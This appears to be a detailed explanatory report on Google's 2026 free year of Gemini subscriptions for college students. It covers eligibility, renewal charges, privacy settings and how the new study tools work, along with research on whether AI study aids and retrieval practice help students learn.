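# Google's free year of Gemini for students and its new study tools (August 2026)

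## What Google announced in August 2026

On 19 August 2026 Google offered eligible college students in the United States a free year of Google AI Pro, a subscription that normally costs $19.99 a month and gives fuller access to the company's AI products. Eligible students in more than 140 other markets could claim a free year of a cheaper subscription, Google AI Plus. The same day Google announced new study tools, including practice quizzes, short lessons and interactive diagrams, some in its Gemini chatbot and others in Google Search. Most of these tools require only a Google account, not a subscription or student status.

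Google announced the changes in two main posts on its blog. Jennifer Shen's *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us* (2026) covers the student plans and the tools in the chatbot. Awaneesh Verma's *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (2026) covers Google Search and never mentions the student subscription. A short Google overview page with the same title as Shen's post lists the offers, the Gemini tools and the Search features under separate headings, and adds a fourth heading for teachers. YouTube (2026) also announced a student discount that day on AI Pro and YouTube Premium together, but students have to pay for this offer.

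Google made a similar offer at its I/O conference in May 2025, a free school year of AI Pro for college students in the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan and the UK, according to Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. The 2026 offer covers far more countries but gives students outside the United States the cheaper plan, so British students got a better deal in 2025. Google left Canada out in August but had added it by late October, according to *Free Year of Gemini for Canadian Students Until December 31* (Quintet, 2026).

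### "Gemini Pro" and Google AI Pro

The free plan is Google AI Pro, but some headlines called it "Gemini Pro". Tom's Guide's *Google is giving students a free year of Gemini Pro* and Android Authority's *Google takes on ChatGPT with a free year of Gemini Pro* (2026) both use the correct name in their text. The mistake is understandable because Google uses "Pro" for two different things.

Google AI Pro is a subscription that bundles the Gemini chatbot, cloud storage and other products. Google introduced it at the 2025 conference to replace an earlier subscription called Gemini Advanced. Gemini Pro is a line of AI models, the trained systems that produce the chatbot's answers. Google released one of these models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. According to Google's *Release Notes* (2026), chatbot users worldwide could select it by choosing "Pro" from a menu, and subscribers had higher usage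 limits. So a student who read in August that Google was giving away "Gemini Pro" could already use the model of that name, up to a limit, without claiming the offer.

Since 9 October 2026, the plan has also affected which model a user gets. The table in Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists only Flash-Lite, the lightest of three kinds of model, for people without a plan. AI Plus adds Flash, the middle one, and only AI Pro and the more expensive AI Ultra include Pro. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, likewise says that free and AI Plus users lose models and AI Pro subscribers lose nothing.

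The table may overstate the loss a little. 9to5Google's *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels* (2026) describes free users as unable to switch models by hand, which leaves open what the automatic setting does for them. The Hungarian site PCWPlus reported in *Az ingyenes Geminiben a Google kiveszi a kezedből az irányítást* that this setting can still use Flash or Pro for tasks it classifies as hard enough, though most tasks go to Flash-Lite. Either way, free users can no longer choose the strong model themselves. By December, Google's plan comparison page, *Get more out of Gemini*, listed a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, for AI Pro and only "auto model selection" for free users, so the August headlines had become somewhat less wrong.

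### What needs the subscription and what doesn't

The rest of this report refers often to several Google products. The Gemini app is Google's AI chatbot, available on the web and on phones; Google also uses the name Gemini for the models behind it. AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above the links on a search results page. AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search, where users can ask follow-up questions. Google Lens lets users search with a photograph, such as one of a flower or a half-finished algebra problem. Gemini Notebook answers questions using documents that the user supplies, such as lecture slides. It was called NotebookLM until July 2026, and Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, reported that it had more than 30 million users.

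Shen writes that four tools are rolling out "to all Gemini app users". They are a student hub that puts the learning features in one place, study notebooks that turn course material into quizzes and lessons, interactive visualizations, and a way to request and discuss long research reports by voice. According to her footnotes, users have to sign in to use the hub and the notebooks, age rules and usage limits apply, and students with school-issued accounts had to wait some weeks for both tools. Verma writes that the practice quizzes in Search are available worldwide in English "free of charge".

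Language and country can affect access more than the plan does. Google excluded the European Economic Area when it brought notebooks to AI Mode. At launch, a student there with a free year of AI Plus could not use notebooks in AI Mode, but an American with no subscription could.

What the subscription does is raise limits, then add storage and extra products. The extras in AI Pro include Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks on the user's behalf, and Gemini inside Gmail and Google Docs. The plans compare roughly like this:

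| | No subscription | Google AI Plus | Google AI Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free for a year to | (always free) | eligible students outside the US | eligible students in the US |
| Study notebooks | yes | yes, with more notebooks and sources | yes, with more notebooks and sources |
| Practice quizzes in Search | yes | yes | yes |
| Usage limit in the Gemini app | standard | 2 times standard | 4 times standard |
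| Models in the Gemini app, December 2026 | automatic selection | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon |
| Cloud storage | 15 GB | 400 GB | 5 TB |

The subscription gives students four times the standard usage limit in the Gemini app, so they can use the study tools more. Google measures usage by the computing each request takes, so a long chat or a research report uses more of the allowance than a quick question. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. Google's help page doesn't give a figure for the standard limit, so students can't work out in advance how many quizzes it allows. Students who study with Gemini every evening might reach the standard limit often, but those who make one study notebook before each exam may never reach it, in which case the higher limit wouldn't help them.

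The Next Web, in *Google is giving college students a free year of AI Pro*, summed up the pitch as "a set of free tools and a year of a paid plan". Google's *Gemini for Students* page, where students could still claim the offer in early December, also presents the study tools first and then what the plan adds.

### How to read the evidence

The tools help a student learn if the student does better with them than without them. The free year helps if the student does better with AI Pro than with ordinary free Gemini, which is a much smaller difference in what the student has. An experiment that gives half a class an AI tutor and the other half nothing is therefore relevant to the tools but only weakly relevant to the free year. To measure the free year's effect directly, researchers would have to randomly assign the subscription among students who all already had free Gemini.

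In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the tool. Students who choose to use a study tool differ from those who don't. They may be keener, or they may be failing and desperate, and either would affect their marks whatever the tool did. Random assignment spreads these and all other differences about evenly between the groups, including differences nobody thought to record. If the groups later score differently, the researchers can credit the tool, though some of the difference may be due to chance.

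A student who does homework with Gemini open will probably hand in better homework, but the mark reflects Gemini's work as well as the student's. A test taken without AI shows what the student has learned. If students learn a method by working through problems, and the chatbot works through the problems for them, their homework marks can rise even though they learn less.

Researchers usually report the result in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores in a group, and dividing by it puts different tests on one scale:

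effect = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ SD

If the average on an exam is 70 points with an SD of 10, and the group with the tool averages 72, the effect is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The same gain moves a student at the 90th percentile only to about the 93rd, because fewer students are left to pass.

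Some care is needed with these numbers. The same two points would count as 0.4 SD in a class whose scores spread half as widely, so a trial in a selective college can report a bigger effect from an identical gain. A quiz on exactly what the tool taught will also tend to show more than a broad final exam. And small trials are noisy. With 100 students in each group, luck alone can easily produce a difference of up to nearly 0.3 SD in either direction, which swamps an effect of 0.2. With 1,000 in each group the figure drops to about 0.09. (Researchers can do somewhat better by adjusting for earlier scores.)

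The effect of being offered a tool also differs from the effect of using it, which matters a lot for a giveaway because plenty of people claim free things and forget them. Suppose a university offers a tool to 1,000 randomly chosen students, 400 of them ever open it, and it raises those students' scores by 0.2 SD and does nothing for the rest. The effect on those who used it is 0.2 SD, but the average effect on everyone offered it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 SD. A university deciding whether to promote the tool needs the average across everyone offered it, while a student who fully intends to use it needs something closer to the effect on users.

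The sounder method is to keep the randomly assigned groups intact and divide the difference in their average scores by the difference in the share of students who used the tool. Comparing the 400 users with the 600 non-users would bring back the bias that arises when keen or desperate students choose to use it. This matters with Gemini because students in the comparison group can use it too. If 40% of the group with the offer and 10% of the other group use the tool, an effect of 0.2 SD on users produces a gap of only 0.06 SD between the groups. Dividing 0.06 by 0.3 recovers the 0.2, provided the offer has no effect on students whose use it doesn't change. Strictly, the result applies only to students who used the tool because of the offer, and they may differ from those who would have used it anyway.

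Not all the evidence on Google's offer comes from trials, and each kind suits a different question:

- Google's own trials of its AI tutor can show whether the tutor teaches anything under conditions that Google helped to arrange. They don't show what happens when a student alone at midnight can switch the tutoring off.
- Experiments by outside researchers can show whether students who get AI do better or worse on an unaided test, and whether a tutor that gives hints differs from a chatbot that gives answers. The AI in them may be another company's, or an older model.
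- Grade records can show whether marks in real courses moved once students had AI. Where students do the work at home, a rise in marks could mean more learning or more help.
- Chat logs can show what students ask for: an explanation or a quiz (tutor use), or the finished essay (delegation). They are silent on what the student remembered a month later.
- Surveys can reach students whose chats nobody has collected, and can ask them why they use AI. People misremember, though, and some won't admit to having an essay written for them.
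- Commercial records, meaning prices, renewal terms and user counts, can show what Google stands to gain from the free year. They have no bearing on whether anyone passes organic chemistry.

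## What the free year includes and what its terms require

The offer is a Google subscription that is free for twelve months, after which Google charges the full price until the student cancels. Two outlets valued the American version differently. Bonk (2026), in *Google is offering college students a year of its AI Pro plan*, wrote that it would normally cost $200. Payne (2026), in *Google is giving college students a full year of Google AI Pro*, valued it at $240, which is twelve payments of $19.99. For students who would never have bought the plan, its value depends on how much they use it and may be much less.

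Shen lists most of what both plans include. Google's student page also lists Gemini Omni in the American plan, and Quintet lists Gemini in Gmail in the plan for other countries.

| | Students in the US | Students elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Google AI Pro | Google AI Plus |
| Usage limit in the Gemini app | 4 times standard | 2 times standard |
| Gemini Spark | yes | not listed |
| Gemini Omni | yes | yes |
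| Gemini in Google apps such as Gmail | yes | yes |
| Storage | 5 TB | 400 GB |
| Google Health Premium | yes | not listed |
| Monthly price after the free year | $19.99 | $4.99 or local equivalent (C$6.99 in Canada) |
| Excluded places | none | Albania, Bolivia, Hong Kong, Macau, Tunisia; Canada until late October |

MacRumors' *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro* (2026) lists AI Plus, too, at four times the standard limit, but Google lists it at twice the standard limit.

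Gemini Spark, the agent in AI Pro, is still in beta. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Spark can use a remote browser, including on websites where the user is logged in, and run code on a remote computer. It can also draw on connected services such as Gmail and repeat tasks on a schedule. The user can stop it or take over the browser at any time. Google tells people to supervise these tasks closely, because Gemini can make purchases or share data with outsiders by mistake.

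Shen lists Gemini Omni first among the benefits of AI Plus but doesn't explain it. AI companies usually use "omni" for a model that handles text, images, sound and video together. None of the study tools in Shen's post requires it.

### Who can claim it

Google's offer terms (2026) require students to be at least 18, be enrolled at a higher education institution and have a personal Google account. They must also add a payment method before the free year starts. SheerID, an outside company, verifies their enrolment. Students must claim the offer by 31 December 2026, so a first-year student who turns 18 in January 2027 can't claim it.

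The plan depends on where the institution is, not where the student comes from. A French student enrolled in Ohio gets AI Pro, and an American doing a degree in Paris gets AI Plus.

According to Google's help page for its earlier student trial, SheerID either confirms enrolment immediately or asks for documents, which can take up to 48 hours to review manually. If the same procedure applies now, students who wait until 31 December risk not being verified in time.

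Several groups of students can't claim at all:

- members of a Google family group, which lets relatives share one plan
- people who get Google One, the subscription service that includes the AI plans, through another company or an affiliate such as the phone carrier Google Fi
- people paying for a discounted Pixel phone bundle
- people with a supervised account, and enterprise purchasers

The family rule probably affects the most students, since a parent may have added them to a shared storage plan years ago. On the older help page, Google advised such students against leaving the shared plan. They could lose storage they already use if they left.

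It's unclear whether students who had an earlier free year can get a second. The August terms don't list them among those excluded, but Google keeps the final decision. The older help page, which predates the August offer, invited Americans who had claimed before to verify again and get 12 more months of "the student discount". Americans could claim the previous offer until 30 April 2026, and a free year claimed that day runs past the new deadline. Google doesn't let students combine the new offer with other Google One offers, so those late claimants probably can't take it.

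Google requires students to be enrolled both to claim the offer and to keep it "for the whole Offer Period". It may ask for more information to verify a student's status, so it could end the plan of someone who graduates in December. The terms don't say whether it will check.

### What happens after twelve months

The twelve months run from the day the student claims the offer rather than from the start of term. An American student who claims AI Pro on 15 September 2026, for example, has it free until mid-September 2027. Google then charges the payment method on file every month until the student cancels.

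The first student cancels on 1 September 2027 and pays nothing. She could have cancelled much earlier, but Google says only that a cancelled membership "may remain active" until the free year ends, so she might have lost the plan early. Cancelling on the first day is the surest way to avoid forgetting, but a calendar reminder for the following August avoids both risks.

The second student forgets to cancel, so Google charges him $19.99 on 15 September 2027 and again in October, November and December. If he notices in early January, he has paid $79.96 before any tax. If he takes a full year to notice, he has paid $239.88. The same lapse on AI Plus costs $19.96 by January or $59.88 over the year, so forgetting is about four times as expensive for Americans.

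The third has stored 300 GB of lecture recordings and photos. She cancels on time and owes nothing, but a free account holds only 15 GB, so she is 285 GB over. Google won't let her store anything new until she deletes the excess or buys a plan. Gmail shares this storage, so a full account can also stop receiving email. She could download the excess before deleting it, which would take nearly 13 hours at 50 megabits a second. Or she could move down to AI Plus, which includes 400 GB for $4.99 a month. A student with 1 TB of files couldn't fit them on that cheaper plan.

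Google says students can cancel by opening Settings and help in the Gemini app on the web, choosing Manage subscription, and then canceling the membership in Google One.

Google says it will not charge automatically "where consent is required under applicable laws", so whether a student is charged automatically depends on their location. In the United States, the main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It requires online sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, adopted a stricter rule requiring cancelling to be as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

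The 2010 statute doesn't require a reminder before a free year ends, though after twelve months a reminder is probably what a student needs most. California requires companies to notify customers between 3 and 21 days before the end of any free trial that lasts longer than 31 days.

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online contracts within 14 days. Since 19 June 2026, companies that sell online have had to offer a withdrawal function on their website or app. In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, an online learning platform, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer normally gets the 14 days once, at the start of the free trial. The customer gets another 14 days when the trial becomes a paid plan only if the company didn't make clear that this would happen. Google discloses it in its footnotes and terms, so a student in the EU who discovers a charge in the thirteenth month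 can cancel future payments but probably can't use the withdrawal right to recover that one.

The first students to claim this offer won't reach renewal until 19 August 2027, so there are no complaints yet about surprise charges when the free year ends.

### What free members don't get

Google treats the free year as a trial, which doesn't include everything that paying members get. Google warns in its terms that students may have different usage limits from paying members and that limits "may change without notice". The advertised limit of four times the standard one therefore describes the plan at sign-up and isn't guaranteed for the full twelve months.

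In October, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google AI Pro trials are misleading, and subscribers are finding out* that Google had reserved Gemini 4 Argon and two of Anthropic's Claude models in Antigravity, its coding platform, for paying AI Pro members. Students on the free year could still use Argon in the Gemini app, so the restriction matters mainly to those who write software. People on trials also don't get a 10% credit at Google's online store or YouTube Premium Lite, a cheaper version of YouTube's paid service. Google adds Premium Lite automatically once a trial becomes a paid subscription.

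For students outside the United States, losing the Pro model from AI Plus is a more noticeable cut. Google promised to email subscribers the date it would take effect for them. *Your Google Subscription Just Lost Most Of Its Value* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some people who had paid for a year in advance called the yearly plans a scam. Students have less to complain about because they paid nothing, but their plan is now weaker than the one they claimed.

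### The YouTube bundle, and trouble with upgrades

MacRumors reports that the student bundle of AI Pro and YouTube Premium costs $8.99 a month in the US, a 70% discount that implies a regular price of about $30. Students can keep the discount for up to four years, but YouTube warns that the bundle may renew at the standard price once student status ends.

A year of the bundle costs $107.88. For someone who only wants AI Pro, that is $107.88 more than the free plan. For someone who would otherwise pay full price for YouTube Premium, it's cheap: Android Authority puts YouTube Premium alone at $15.99 a month, or $191.88 over twelve monthly payments. (YouTube has long had a student price of its own, so the real saving is probably smaller.)

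The bundle costs less over four years, at $431.52. A free year of AI Pro followed by three years at full price costs $719.64 and doesn't include YouTube Premium. The cheapest way to have AI Pro for four years might be to take the free year and then switch to the bundle, if Google still sells it in 2027 and accepts people who have had the free plan.

However, some students have already lost a free year of AI Plus after accepting a discounted upgrade to AI Pro. Keverenge (2026), in *Google AI Pro upgrades are turning into a costly headache*, collected their complaints from Reddit and Google's support forums in late October. Google cancelled the upgrades and refunded the money without being asked, and the accounts dropped to the free tier instead of returning to AI Plus.

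One student reported upgrading on 14 October, when the checkout page showed AI Pro lasting through December 2027. The student received a refund on 24 October, which left them with neither plan. Another student, in the UK, had paid £4.79 for the upgrade. The cancellation left their storage full, and they reportedly had to subscribe again to get the space back.

Under Google's existing policy, a student who upgrades from the free year to a paid membership can't claim the free year again. Google hadn't said whether it would make an exception for people whose upgrades it had cancelled. One student shared an email, apparently from Google's support staff, requesting eight pieces of information, including screenshots from SheerID and details of the university. Keverenge had asked Google for an explanation but hadn't yet received one.

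These are forum posts, and nobody outside Google knows how many students had the same problem. But several people independently described the same sequence of events, and the refund notices support their accounts. The complaints all come from students who paid to upgrade from the free plan.

### What Google can do with chats and uploads

Google doesn't offer the free year on school-issued accounts, so a student who wants the higher limits has to use a personal account. Google has much more freedom to use what students type and upload on personal accounts. The privacy notice covers those accounts, and Google (2026) explains the rules for school and work accounts on a separate page.

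On a personal account, most of this depends on a setting called Keep Activity.

| | Personal account, Keep Activity on | Personal account, Keep Activity off | School-issued account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google trains AI models on chats | yes | no, unless the student sends feedback | no, unless it has permission |
| People may read chats | yes, a subset | for safety, or after feedback | no, unless Google has permission |
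| How long Google keeps chats | 18 months by default | 72 hours | up to 36 months, as the school decides |

When Keep Activity is on, students can delete their chats or reduce how long Google keeps them from 18 months to three. If reviewers have already read a chat, Google disconnects it from the student's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the student deletes it. Google uses transcripts of spoken conversations to improve its services, but doesn't use the recordings by default. It doesn't use Gemini chats to choose ads, and it promises to tell users if that changes.

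Gemini Spark and the Gemini app's connection to Gmail and Google Drive work only when Keep Activity is on. An American student who turns it off for privacy therefore loses one of the main things that AI Pro adds to free Gemini. For a single sensitive question, a student can use a temporary chat, which Google doesn't train on even when the setting is on.

If a student with Keep Activity off sends feedback on a bad answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any files in them. It can use all of this to improve its AI, and it keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

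Whether Google can train on a file also depends on where a student uploads it. A file uploaded to an ordinary chat is part of the saved activity that Google can train on. Google writes that files added to a notebook as sources "are not used directly for training", but conversations about a notebook follow the Keep Activity setting. If that setting is on, Google could still train on source text quoted in an answer. Google also tells users to upload only material they have the rights or permission to use. Lecture slides often belong to the lecturer or the university, so a student who is allowed to study from them may still need permission to upload them.

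When people use Gemini inside Gmail, Docs or Drive, Google does not use their content there to train its models, according to its *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*. That protection covers an essay a student gets help with in Docs, but Google can train on the same essay if the student pastes it into the Gemini app with Keep Activity on.

School-issued accounts give students stronger protection from Google but less privacy from their university. Administrators decide whether to save Gemini conversations and for how long, can turn the app off, and have logs of how people use it. Students with both a school and a personal account can divide their work between them, for instance by keeping an unpublished thesis on the school account and using the free year for everything else.

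## How the study tools in the Gemini app work

The student hub that Google added to the Gemini app in August is mostly a page of links. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live adds Deep Research as Notebooks come to AI Mode*, it opens from the app's side panel and links to flashcards, practice quizzes, the other study tools and the subscription offer. The most ambitious tool is the study notebook, which does much of the planning that students would otherwise do themselves.

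### Study notebooks

Google launched study notebooks on 25 June 2026. A student starts by uploading a syllabus, notes or readings, or by typing what she wants to learn. According to Walport (2026), in *5 ways to learn with study notebooks in the Gemini app*, Gemini then writes a diagnostic quiz to find gaps in her knowledge. It follows the quiz with short lessons to fill those gaps, each with practice questions based on the uploaded material. The student can stop partway through a lesson to ask about it.

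Gemini divides the student's goal into more than 100 learning objectives and groups them into topics. A dashboard labels them "Strengths," "Focus areas" or "Not started" and ranks the lessons to do next. Kirtikar and Walport (2026) write in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* that lessons update with each quiz result and each new upload.

Take an invented example. Dana, a first-year chemistry student, has an exam on acids and bases in eight days. On Sunday she uploads her syllabus, five sets of lecture slides and photos of her handwritten notes. She does well on the diagnostic quiz until it reaches buffers, which are mixtures that resist changes in pH. With her permission, Gemini also puts the exam date in Google Calendar. (Shen announced this feature in August for "the coming weeks", along with graphs and images in the lessons.)

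On Monday her first lesson is on buffers. One question asks for the pH of a solution containing 0.10 M acetic acid and 0.20 M acetate, and the lesson gives the formula:

pH = pKa + log([acetate] ÷ [acid]) = 4.76 + log 2 = 5.06

Dana inverts the ratio and answers 4.46. Gemini marks it wrong and explains why, and buffers stay among her focus areas. On Wednesday she gets three similar questions right, the label on buffers changes, and a lesson on titration moves to the top of the list. On Thursday she uploads that day's slides, which add objectives. By Saturday most of her dashboard reads "Strengths," but she hasn't written out a full solution on paper, which her exam will require.

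She has reason to be a bit suspicious of those labels. A diagnostic quiz with 20 questions, each testing one objective, would leave at least 80 of the 100 untested. Walport doesn't say how long the quiz is or how many correct answers make a strength. If two were enough and each question had four options, a student who guessed every time would get both right once in 16 attempts, so across 100 objectives she would be credited with about six strengths by luck. More quizzes would correct some of these errors if Gemini keeps testing topics it has already labelled as strengths.

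### What grounding does

Study notebooks rely on grounding, which means the software gives the model the student's documents and instructs it to answer from them. Without those documents, a model answers from patterns it learned in training, which cover most of first-year chemistry but not what Dana's lecturer chose to teach. A grounded quiz is more likely to use her lecturer's notation and leave out the chapter the course skipped. Grounding also makes invented facts less likely, because the model's input includes the relevant passage.

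Gemini Notebook keeps to a student's documents more strictly than the Gemini app does. Its chat answers use only the student's sources, according to Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, and each citation links to the quoted passage. In the Gemini app, chats with a notebook can also include web searches and Gemini's other tools, as Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* explains. Notebooks sync between the two products, so a student can ask the same question about the same lecture slides in both, but the app's answer may draw partly on other websites. Gemini Notebook is therefore the better choice for checking what the course taught.

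Grounding can't correct errors in the documents. If a slide misprints the pKa of acetic acid as 4.67, a quiz that follows the slide will use 4.97 as the answer to the buffer question and mark the correct 5.06 wrong. The model can also misread handwriting, or find the right formula but make an arithmetic mistake. In that case the citation is a little misleading, because it leads to a real passage that doesn't support the result.

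Some mistakes come from how the model itself handles a document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave AI models documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and told them to answer only from the text. The best model at the time, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded in about 84% of cases. Newer models probably do better. Google helped create the test, and AI models marked the answers.

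The software may also miss relevant passages in a large notebook. A notebook source can contain up to 500,000 words, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*, and free users can add 50 sources, or up to 25 million words in total. No Gemini model can read that much at once, so the software has to select passages.

The subscription may help with long documents. Before August, the Gemini app could take in 32,000 tokens at a time without a plan, 128,000 on AI Plus and 1 million on AI Pro. Google equates 1 million tokens with about 1,500 pages of text, so the free limit was about 48 pages and the AI Plus limit about 192. Google warns that responses may overlook content or miss connections when files exceed the limit. A student who asks Gemini to compare arguments across a 300-page reader could get a better answer on AI Pro, if those limits still apply. The extra capacity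 probably makes no difference for Dana's question about one slide.

### Guided Learning

Guided Learning is a setting that makes Gemini behave more like a tutor. *New Gemini app tools to help students learn, understand and study* (Shen, 2025) introduced it as a way to work through problems step by step instead of just getting quick answers. If Dana gives it her buffer problem, it might ask which substance is the acid, wait for her reply, and then ask what happens to the pH when there is more acetate than acid.

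Chatbots don't naturally do this, partly because of how companies train them. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, people compare pairs of its replies, and further training makes it produce more of the kind they prefer. Someone who asks a question usually prefers a complete answer.

*LearnLM: Improving Gemini for Learning* (2024) describes how Google's LearnLM Team added tutoring conversations to this later training. The conversations came with instructions about how to teach, such as to give a hint but not the solution, and the training rewarded replies that followed them. The team trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes, rather than a single fixed style, because teachers disagree about which style is best.

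Guided Learning launched on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tuned in this way, according to TestingCatalog's *Students get free Google AI Pro with new Guided Learning mode*. When a student chooses the setting, the app presumably places instructions of this kind before their first message. Google has since replaced the launch model several times, so the tutoring may now differ somewhat.

A student can leave Guided Learning in a few seconds. If Dana's problem set is due in 20 minutes, she can open an ordinary chat, paste in the question and copy the solution. She might not even need to leave, since a model that follows instructions also tends to follow the student's, including "just tell me the answer." Shen doesn't explain how Guided Learning handles a student who keeps asking. Google could make the setting stricter, but that would probably send more students to the ordinary chat or to another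 company's chatbot.

A good hint also requires a correct solution. If the model inverts the buffer ratio, its hints will lead Dana to the wrong answer, 4.46, and she may trust it more than one she had copied because she did each step herself. Kirtikar and Walport call Guided Learning "proven to drive positive learning outcomes", which presumably refers to Google's own trials of its tutor.

### Interactive visualizations

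When a student asks Gemini to "show me" how something works, it can reply with a small simulation. The model writes a program for that question, and the app runs it inside the chat. Google's *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026) gives the example of the moon's orbit, where the user can change the initial velocity and the strength of gravity and see whether the orbit stays stable. When the feature launched in April, users had to select the Pro model, but by August Google no longer mentioned that requirement.

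A program written on request can illustrate an unusual question that no textbook publisher would have covered, but nobody checks the program before the student sees it. By contrast, PhET is a collection of free science simulations from the University of Colorado whose designers watch students use each simulation and revise it before release.

Suppose Dana asks for a simulation of adding sodium hydroxide to acetic acid, both at 0.10 M. An oversimplified program might use the buffer formula for the whole curve. The middle of the curve would look fine, but the formula would fail at two important points. Before Dana adds any base, it ignores the small amount of acetate that the acid produces by itself, so it takes the logarithm of zero. Once the base has used up all the acid, it divides by zero. The correct pH is about 2.9 at the first point and about 8.7 at the second. Dana can check both values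 against a textbook if she knows to look at those points.

Google's announcement includes no accuracy test, but researchers have tested this kind of programming. *InteractScience* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 AI models on writing interactive demonstrations in five scientific fields, checking both the controls and the pictures. The models still had trouble combining scientific knowledge with working code. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the result is probably too pessimistic for December 2026. But a student's one-line request leaves more for the model to decide than a carefully written test question does.

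Shen introduces the feature with the question "Prefer learning with visuals?", but students don't have to think of themselves as visual learners to benefit. Nearly everyone finds a titration easier to follow on a graph. *Learning Styles* (Pashler et al., 2008), a review of the research, found almost no sound evidence that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred style.

### Deep Research in Gemini Live

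Deep Research is Google's tool for questions that need many searches. It plans the work, runs the searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. Gemini Live is the Gemini app's voice conversation feature. Since 19 August, students have been able to ask Gemini Live for a Deep Research report, lock the phone while Gemini works, and discuss the result by voice after a notification arrives.

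In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du and colleagues (2025) tested Deep Research and its competitors on 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. They checked whether the web pages cited in each report supported the statements attached to them. About 81% of the citations from Google's tool, which then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed this check. Its reports averaged 111 supported citations, more than any competitor's in the comparison. Together, these figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations per report. Newer models may well have reduced the share of unsupported citations, but a percentage doesn't show which ones are unsupported, so a student writing an essay still has to open the pages she relies on.

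Students are less likely to check sources when using voice. They can click on a doubtful source in a written report, but when listening they hear supported and unsupported claims in the same confident tone. Voice discussion suits a first look at a topic, and the written report is safer for anything a student plans to cite.

On 2 December, Google began rolling out a new voice model, Gemini 4 Live, to all Gemini Live users, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's announcements. The model starts speaking after about 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for the previous model, which makes conversation easier.

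### Free access, limits and later additions

The table shows who can use each tool without a subscription and what limits apply, using Google's most recent figures where it publishes them.

| Tool | Who can use it free | Limits | Added August to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student hub | people signed in to a personal account; school accounts later | general usage limit | the hub itself |
| Study notebooks | people signed in to a personal account; school accounts if the administrator allows it | 100 notebooks with 50 sources each; 200 with 100 on AI Plus; 500 with 300 on AI Pro | school and work accounts of all ages; graphs, images and Calendar dates announced |
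| Guided Learning | Gemini app users | general usage limit | students of all ages in Google Classroom, if the administrator allows it |
| Interactive visualizations | Gemini app users who meet the age rules | general usage limit | school and work accounts |
| Deep Research in Gemini Live | Gemini app users, with some age and device restrictions | before August, 5 reports a month; 12 a day on AI Plus; 20 a day on AI Pro | use by voice; Gemini 4 Live |
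| Flashcards and quizzes in Gemini Notebook | Gemini Notebook users | same notebook and source limits as above | images, a stopwatch and review reminders |

The notebook figures come from Google's *Learn about Gemini Notebook’s plans*. Google also advertises "unlimited uploads" for study notebooks on the student version of AI Plus, which seems to conflict with the limit of 100 sources per notebook. Few students will reach either number in a single course. Paying made the biggest difference for Deep Research. Five reports a month might cover one essay, while 20 a day is more than most students could read. Google has since begun to measure usage by how much computing it takes, so those exact limits may no longer apply.

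Google described the June launch of study notebooks as global, but McNeal (2026) reported in *Google removes the age barrier for Gemini study notebooks* on 22 September that they weren't yet available in the European Economic Area. Google promised them there within weeks, according to the same report.

Google kept adding to Gemini Notebook through the autumn. TestingCatalog's *Gemini Notebook adds Voice Chats and Interactive Reports* (2026) lists spoken conversations about the student's sources, lecture recording on phones, interactive study overviews, new quizzes and short educational videos. Students also gained access to hundreds of textbooks (Tom's Guide, *Google just gave students access to hundreds of textbooks in Gemini Notebook*), which give the model more reliable material than hurried notes. Google improved the flashcards in late November, and students can now schedule review reminders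 through the Gemini mobile app without a subscription (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Notebook's flashcards just got a lot better for studies*).

### Retrieval practice, spacing and feedback

Kirtikar and Walport write that students who tested study notebooks praised them for encouraging "active recall". Psychologists usually call this retrieval practice, which means trying to remember something instead of rereading it.

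In the best-known experiment on self-testing, Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), students read short passages, then either reread them or wrote down everything they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later the rereaders did better, recalling 81% of the ideas against 75%. A week later they recalled 42%, while the students who had tested themselves recalled 56%. This helps to explain why students reread so much, because rereading works better if they check straight away, and few of them compare the two methods again a week later.

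Later experiments mostly support this. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) combined the results of many of them and found that testing beat restudying by about 0.5 SD on average. Most were short laboratory studies with a final test on the same material, so the gain on a broad exam is probably smaller. The advantage was larger when students got feedback (0.73 SD) than when they didn't (0.39 SD).

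Feedback matters especially for multiple-choice quizzes, because a student who picks a wrong option may later remember it as correct. Butler and Roediger (2008) found that showing the right answer reduces this problem. But Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, found that although feedback helped on average, performance fell in more than a third of the cases they reviewed. They suggested that feedback helps less when it shifts attention from the task to the person. By that reasoning, the explanation of Dana's upside-down ratio should help her more than a label listing buffers as a weakness.

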